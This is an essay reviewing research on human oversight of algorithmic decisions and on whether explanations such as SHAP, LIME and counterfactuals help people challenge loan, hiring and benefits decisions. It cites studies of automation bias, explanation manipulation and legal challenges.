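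Newer research looks at advice from language models. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a paper on gender bias in recruitment, cites a hiring experiment called *No Thoughts Just AI*, in which participants screened CVs with simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations favoured particular racial groups, participants favoured the same groups up to 90% of the time. People given no advice or neutral advice chose all groups equally often. That maximum of 90% is well above the professionals' 55%, but the CVs were of similar quality, so participants had little else to go on. Because the recommendations were simulated, the experiment measured how people respond to biased advice, not how biased current models are.

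### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents with this kind of evidence. They take three approaches:

- Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, and Green sees the same loophole in them, a token human signature.
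- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Officials in courts and child welfare offices generally have that already, and Green finds that people's overrides usually make decisions worse.
- Seven require "meaningful" human input, from someone who can override the system, understands it and weighs all the relevant information.

Green doubts that people can do what the third approach requires, although it appears to address the problems with the other two. In experiments, automation bias has persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. People who try to weigh every factor also give more weight to those the software measures. In simulated court cases, a risk score made judges, law students and laypeople care more about risk relative to other considerations.

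Green's second objection is that oversight rules make bad systems look safe and shift blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a man after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and the police chief called the investigators' work "sloppy". It probably was sloppy, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and neither he nor the companies accepted blame for choosing to use or sell it.

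The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* shows how the promise of human oversight can replace a decision about the software itself. The court let judges consider risk scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that the court's worries about errors and fairness remain if it does.

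If an agency expects its staff to overrule a system often, Green thinks it should improve the system or stop using it. Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then see the justification, and the agency could not use the system until it had passed a democratic review.

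The Dutch tax authorities would have struggled to show that oversight worked when officials did not know why the model had selected a family. Public review matters because an agency can write a reassuring justification for almost anything, and Robodebt showed that officials may also conceal legal advice. But the proposal requires more work than a small council buying a simple scheduling tool could reasonably do. It also does not help someone who has already received a wrong decision, so it can't replace a right to human review.

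Lawmakers still rely on the safeguard Green criticised. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a person involved as the emerging default for American government AI, in both the White House's policy framework and state bills.

### Can reviewers get better?

One reply to Green is that agencies could train and equip reviewers properly before giving up on them. The best evidence for this concerns the order in which reviewers see information. In a second study, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked 1,156 people to make predictions about defendants and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default, and compared several ways of presenting the software's score. The table shows what share of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the software each method closed.

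| What participants saw | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| The score, straight away | 46% | 68% |
| The score, after making their own estimate | 60% | 82% |
| The score, and then the real outcome of each case | 1% | 33% |

Making an estimate first helped participants end up closer to the software. Their first estimates also improved, apparently because they had learned from seeing earlier scores. Estimating first also shrank the racial difference in how much the score raised estimates, by more than four-fifths. An employer could easily apply this by hiding Marta's ranking until the recruiter has read her application and recorded an opinion.

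Even with this method, participants could not judge how accurate the software was, and they did not rely on it more when it was right. Much of the improvement came from agreeing more often with good software, which would not help if the software were bad.

Training has a weaker record. Telling participants the real outcome after every case, as a form of training, made their predictions worse than those of people who saw only the score. Many responded to seeing that each borrower either defaulted or didn't by predicting a 0% or 100% risk, although the best estimate was usually in between. Feedback on 100 cases at a time might work better, since it would show a loan officer how often the borrowers she rated a 30% risk defaulted. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted feedback and clearer guidance on when to override.

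Giving reviewers explanations has not reliably helped them correct errors either. Explanations had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust in the advice. In Green and Chen's loan task, participants who saw which factors drove the score relied on it more when it was accurate, but in the task about defendants they relied on it less. *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) also tested counterfactual explanations, and found that explanations did not make people's predictions more accurate, fair and reliable all at once. Some studies in Green's review found that explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

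An explanation that does little to help people estimate a risk could still reveal that a model used an improper factor, such as citizenship in the Dutch childcare benefits model.

**Workload** surely matters, but these experiments did not vary it. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School (2025), the public policy school where Green teaches. Participants in the first risk-score study also worked quickly. Half finished within 12 minutes, or less than 30 seconds per defendant, including the time spent on surveys and instructions. Their results may therefore apply more to the bank officer with two minutes per file than to a reviewer with an afternoon. An agency could test whether giving reviewers an afternoon would raise *c* enough to justify the cost.

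**Incentives** are the other common suggestion. Both the risk-score participants and the European professionals earned more for better choices but still did worse than the software, so a small bonus for accuracy is evidently not enough. Stopping managers from discouraging overrides, as some did in the Polish job centres, may be more important, since no interface can make reviewers independent under that pressure.

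### What laboratory tasks leave out

In most of these experiments, the reviewers had little information that the software lacked. The risk-score participants saw the facts the model used, plus each defendant's race and sex. The European professionals saw only facts that the generic software could also use. These tasks test whether people can weigh a few facts better than a statistical model, and there was never much reason to expect that they could. They don't test what happens when Ana sends in a permanent contract that the bank's software cannot record.

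Real officials sometimes do have such information. Green cites an evaluation which found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases, though a case study can show only how loan officers use their knowledge, not how often they are right. But London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were.

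Experiments are also short: a participant makes 12, 25 or 40 choices, while a benefits official may work with the same system for years. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia relied on risk scores less over time, but staff elsewhere might stop checking a system that has rarely been wrong. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to measure such changes, and classifies earlier studies by whether they took place in real use and whether they tried to track the effects of repeated exposure.

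Finally, a real reviewer can be held to account. An official who has to sign a letter to Jo, and may have to defend it at a tribunal, might read the file more carefully than an anonymous worker earning five or eight cents a prediction. Or she might follow the software because nobody will blame her for it. The experiments can't show which response is more common.

### When the software is usually right

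The software in Green and Chen's first study was only moderately accurate. Given one defendant who broke the terms of release and one who didn't, it rated the first as the higher risk about two-thirds of the time. The case for having a person check every decision gets weaker as systems improve, even if reviewers get no worse.

When a system's error rate is 20%, review reduces errors only if reviewers are more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. They must be more than nine times as likely at an error rate of 10%, and more than 49 times at 2%. If reviewers overturned 40% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones, as in the first example, review would raise a 2% error rate to 6.1%.

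The job also becomes harder to do well, because an officer who reads 50 files a day would see one error on average and would have good reason to expect the next file to contain no error.

But a low average error rate can hide a group for whom the software is often wrong. Suppose a bank's system errs in 2% of all cases, but in 30% of those where the applicant has recently recovered from an illness. For that group, review corrects more errors than it introduces if reviewers are more than about 2.3 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. But the bank will have difficulty finding these applicants because the software does not record illness. A complaint from someone like Ana may be the only way the bank learns which files to review.

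## Tests of whether explanations help people challenge decisions

If complaints are often the only way a bank learns of its software's mistakes, refused applicants need to be able to tell when they have grounds to complain. Explanations are supposed to help with this. Engineers have developed many methods for explaining a model's decisions, but the popular ones reveal little about whether a decision was right. In some experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept a bad decision.

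### Two ways to explain a refusal

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the result, for example 40% of a refusal to the applicant's debts. SHAP, the averaging method in the Dutch regulator's draft, is one example. LIME is another. It generates fictional applicants similar to Ana, runs the model on each, fits a simple weighted sum to the results and gives the weights as the explanation.

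A counterfactual explanation, as Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gives the smallest change to Ana's data that would have reversed the decision. It amounts to an optimisation problem:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *p*(*x*′) > *τ*

*x* is the recorded facts about Ana, *x*′ is an altered version of them, and *d* measures how different the two are. As before, *p* is the estimated chance that she will repay and *τ* is the bank's threshold. The bank can solve this by trying different inputs, without knowing how the model works inside.

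The answer depends on how the bank defines *d*. Suppose Ana has €10,000 of debt and earns €50,000 a year. Her estimate is 0.71 and the threshold is 0.80. Each €1,000 less debt adds 0.02, each €1,000 more income adds 0.01, and an address in another district adds 0.12. (The figures are invented, and the bank considers only steps of €1,000.)

| Change to Ana's data | New estimate | Size in euros | Size relative to her current figure |
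|---|---|---|---|
| Less debt | 0.81 | €5,000 | 50% |
| More income | 0.81 | €10,000 | 20% |
| An address in another district | 0.83 | – | – |

If the bank measures changes in euros, it will tell Ana that she needed €5,000 less debt, but if it measures them as percentages, it will say she needed €10,000 more income. Both answers are true. The answer about her address is also true, but the bank may reasonably exclude it because applicants can't easily move house.

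That exclusion makes sense for advising Ana, but not for helping her challenge the refusal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that the two purposes tend to need different counterfactuals. Advice should concern things people can change, while a challenge usually rests on a factor the organisation should not have used, such as race or age, which people mostly can't change. Huang and Grote would let people rely on any counterfactual that exposes such a factor, even if it isn't the smallest change. They also warn of "explanation hacking", in which an organisation picks whichever true explanation suits it best.

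### Unstable and rigged explanations

LIME's results depend on how closely the invented applicants resemble the real one. Suppose the bank's model ignores any debt reduction below €5,000 but raises its estimate sharply at that point. Debt will appear irrelevant if LIME varies Ana's debt by at most €1,000, but may appear to be the main factor if LIME varies it by up to €10,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that small changes to the input can produce different explanations of the same prediction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in a test on artificial data. SHAP can still mislead, because in the American example it would consistently give equal shares to Ana's debts and her new job without revealing that the damage came from their combination.

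A dishonest organisation can also rig its model so that explanations hide its discrimination. Explanation methods often test a model on combinations of facts that hardly any real person has, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. A rigged model could recognise such cases and apply a harmless rule to them while discriminating against real applicants. The explanation would then describe the harmless rule. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that an adversary can manipulate SHAP and can train models whose counterfactuals are unstable, though this research does not show that lenders do so.

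Even an honest and correct counterfactual can mislead. In an example from Günther and colleagues, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older won't matter. Both assumptions may be wrong if the model is complex.

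Günther and colleagues propose that the bank state the limits of its advice on an "explanation card". They built one from German credit data for an applicant who needed 100 Deutschmarks in savings to get credit. According to the card, the advice to save that amount holds "as long as you do not open a checking account". Most applicants would find that condition odd and might ask the bank to defend it. They couldn't do that if they had received only the counterfactual, which gives the savings target without the condition.

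### Faithful explanations of wrong decisions

Suppose a counterfactual shows that Ana would have got the loan with €50 less debt. Treating two nearly identical applicants so differently seems inconsistent. But as Freiesleben and colleagues point out about such oddities, the mistake could be approving the applicant with €50 less debt rather than rejecting Ana.

This weakens the case for explanations less than it may seem to, because a €50 difference could well be enough to start a review. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed for that from the stronger evidence needed to overturn a decision. They discuss Kyle Behm, whose lawsuit claimed that employers had rejected him for service jobs because of personality tests that penalised his bipolar disorder. A counterfactual explanation could have confirmed that he was denied an interview because of his test results. He would still have needed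 other evidence, such as reports from earlier jobs, to show that the disorder did not affect his work.

Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that could overturn a decision under the organisation's own standards. Two kinds appeared in Ana's case: a wrong entry in her file and a relevant fact the software ignored. The third is a difference between the results of equally good models. Training a model involves some arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but give different results for Ana.

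If the bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse her while 30 approve her, then at least 30 of them are wrong about her, whichever answer her data supports. Unless the bank has a good reason to prefer the model it used, there is at least a 30% chance that this model was wrong. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares. Agreement among the models does not prove that a refusal was right, since all 100 may have learned from the same biased data. Training and checking so many models would also add to the bank's costs, as Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge.

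### Is the right to an explanation a fiction?

Researchers have put more effort into inventing explanation methods than into deciding what they are for. *Position* (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainable AI and found that 77% proposed new methods, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) compared explainable AI methods with the requirements of several areas of European law. They concluded that each area needs different things from an explanation and that no current method fully meets those needs, especially for correctness and for estimates of how certain the explanation is. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber have since reviewed the research meant to connect law and explainable AI, and found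 that most of it fails to do so.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, calls the result a "regulatory fiction", because a company can comply formally without giving customers anything they can use. Górski draws partly on earlier studies in which lawyers saw the output of explanation programs. In one, the program highlighted the passages that had most influenced its classification of a text. The lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument, were unsure how to interpret the highlighting. If lawyers struggle with such output, most loan applicants will too. But this is an objection to sending people raw technical output, and a company can use the same analysis to write a clear letter. The EU Court of Justice has already ruled that a bare formula is not enough.

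### What lay people notice

Experiments give some support to specific explanations. *Explaining Models* (2019) found that explanations of single decisions were better than general ones at helping people tell whether a model had treated someone unfairly.

People also recognise discrimination when an explanation admits it. Participants in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) rated a hiring decision much less fair when the stated reason was discriminatory than when it was the applicant's experience or when there was no explanation. But the paper notes that real employers would not give such a reason, because they could face prosecution.

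Discrimination is harder to see when a model uses a neutral-looking proxy for a protected trait, such as neighbourhood in place of ethnicity. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped participants recognise bias when the model used the protected trait itself, but not when it used a proxy. The explanations also made participants' own decisions less equal between men and women, so noticing that a model is unfair evidently doesn't stop people from following it.

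An irrelevant explanation can be worse than a short one. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani built a model that predicted that every black male law graduate would fail the bar exam and every other graduate would pass. They asked 83 people to judge eight candidates each after seeing the model's prediction. All participants saw the candidate's profile and learned that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. One group saw nothing more, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's grades and short profiles of similar candidates.

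All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed the rule, and nobody worked it out in full. People who received the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other two groups. In the group that received the least information, 12 of 28 people reported a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups.

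The accuracy figure is true but can mislead. The model was right about 93.7% of the time, while predicting that every candidate would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

The groups were small, and the researchers deliberately left out measures that would have exposed the bias, such as how much weight the model gave to race. The experiment is therefore a good reason to specify what an explanation must contain, but not to abandon explanations. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), in which non-experts made parole decisions with and without AI help, supports this reading. It reports that explanations designed to address fairness made their decisions fairer.

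All these participants judged other people's cases. Ana would have more reason to doubt a refusal, and she knows facts about herself that no participant could know about a stranger. But she sees only one decision, and most of Correll and colleagues' participants missed the pattern even after seeing eight.

### From an explanation to a successful challenge

None of these experiments followed anyone through an appeal. Some measured outcomes further removed from an appeal, such as which explanations people like. In *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026), participants read 32 loan scenarios and chose the more useful of two pieces of feedback from the bank. A refused applicant might well prefer friendly advice about her next application to a fact that would help her overturn the refusal.

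Surveys of real users suggest other obstacles. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey by Sarah Myers West of people whose posts online platforms had removed. The 230 who appealed had difficulties with the process. Another 245 did not appeal, and some said they didn't know how or didn't expect a reply. Clear instructions and a deadline for the platform to reply might have solved these last two problems, but a better explanation of the removal would not have.

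Most evidence about how companies answer requests for an explanation comes from lawsuits. CK received a phrase about "equal weighting", and Uber sent drivers more information about its human reviewers but nothing about the automated part. These replies are probably worse than average, because people who get a useful answer have less reason to sue. Researchers could get more representative evidence by having volunteers send the same request to a random sample of companies and checking the replies against what the software had done.

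*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal challenges to algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Evidence here includes the system's inputs or outputs, or enough data about other people to reveal a pattern, but a stated reason alone is not enough.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 31 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the decided cases, 93% of those with evidence succeeded, compared with 9% of those without. Six of the eight cases that failed despite having evidence were lawsuits against online platforms, which US law largely shields from liability for what users post.

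Stewart warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which disputes reach court and leave a record. The coding may exaggerate it too. People who could make a specific, testable claim about the system were counted as having partial evidence, so the difference may partly be due to precise claims doing better than vague ones. The undecided cases add uncertainty. If all 17 without evidence eventually succeeded and all 31 with evidence failed, the success rates would be 64% and 72% respectively.

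One of the successful cases relied on results for many applicants, which an individual explanation can't provide. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, obtained a $365,000 settlement from the tutoring company iTutorGroup. It used these results to show that the company's software systematically rejected older applicants. A single applicant who received a seemingly honest letter about her qualifications would have had little chance of discovering this.

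### Explanations written by language models

A language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any decision. An employer could ask one to rank Marta's application and explain the ranking in two sentences, but the Dutch regulator warns in its draft guidelines that such an explanation may not describe how the model reached the ranking.

The usual technical tools don't supply adequate explanations. Some engineers look at attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how much it draws on each part of a text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that these weights are not explanations, and that highlighting the words the output is most sensitive to fails basic checks.

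Outsiders can still test whether a written reason is complete. In an invented example, a tester submits 200 applications to a language model twice, changing only the applicants' first names from male to female, and 30 of the rankings change. Because language models can give different answers to the same input, the tester also resubmits the original applications unchanged, and only four rankings change. If the model attributes all the rankings to "relevant experience", its explanations leave out the effect of the names. The test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require far more applications than Marta's own.

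### Simpler models, legal reasons and outside testers

A bank can avoid some of these problems by using a model simple enough to need no separate explanation program. If a scorecard's points were public, Ana could work out every change that would get her the loan, including a different address. Górski says banks often choose simple models already, but use that simplicity mainly to improve the models rather than to inform customers. A more complex model may predict better, in which case choosing the simple one means more wrong decisions. A simple rule can also be a bad one, as Robodebt's division by 26 was.

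Górski proposes requiring a justification, meaning an argument that connects the facts of the case with the relevant law and contract terms. Judges are similarly expected to give reasons that support their rulings, not to describe their brain activity or stray thoughts. Polish judges may follow an expert's opinion, but they can't justify a ruling merely by saying that the expert reached that conclusion. Górski thinks a bank likewise should not be able to justify a decision merely by citing a credit score.

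A convincing justification may not be the real reason for a decision. If the software marked Ana down for her neighbourhood, an employee could still write a convincing letter about her debts. This matters less where the law fixes what a person is entitled to. To justify Jo's debt, the Australian government would have had to name a law that allowed it to average her income, and no such law existed. A bank has much more freedom to refuse a loan, so a plausible letter is harder to disprove. Justifications in credit and hiring therefore need to come with some evidence of what the software did.

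Stewart would give affected people a right to test the system with altered inputs without seeing its code, and in high-risk areas would have licensed representatives do it for them. Huang and Grote, like Freiesleben and colleagues, would let people run a limited number of tests. The limit would make it harder to copy or manipulate the model, but it could be too low to find discrimination. Huang and Grote give the example of software that rejects a woman who is not white and would still reject her if only her race or only her gender were changed, but not if both were. Testing each trait alone and in every combination takes three tests for two traits and 1,023 for ten.

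A representative who acts for many people could run that many tests and compare the results across applicants. She should also check the results against the organisation's records of real decisions, in case the system treats tests differently from real applications. Even unlimited testing would not help Ana with her permanent contract, because the software has no field for it.
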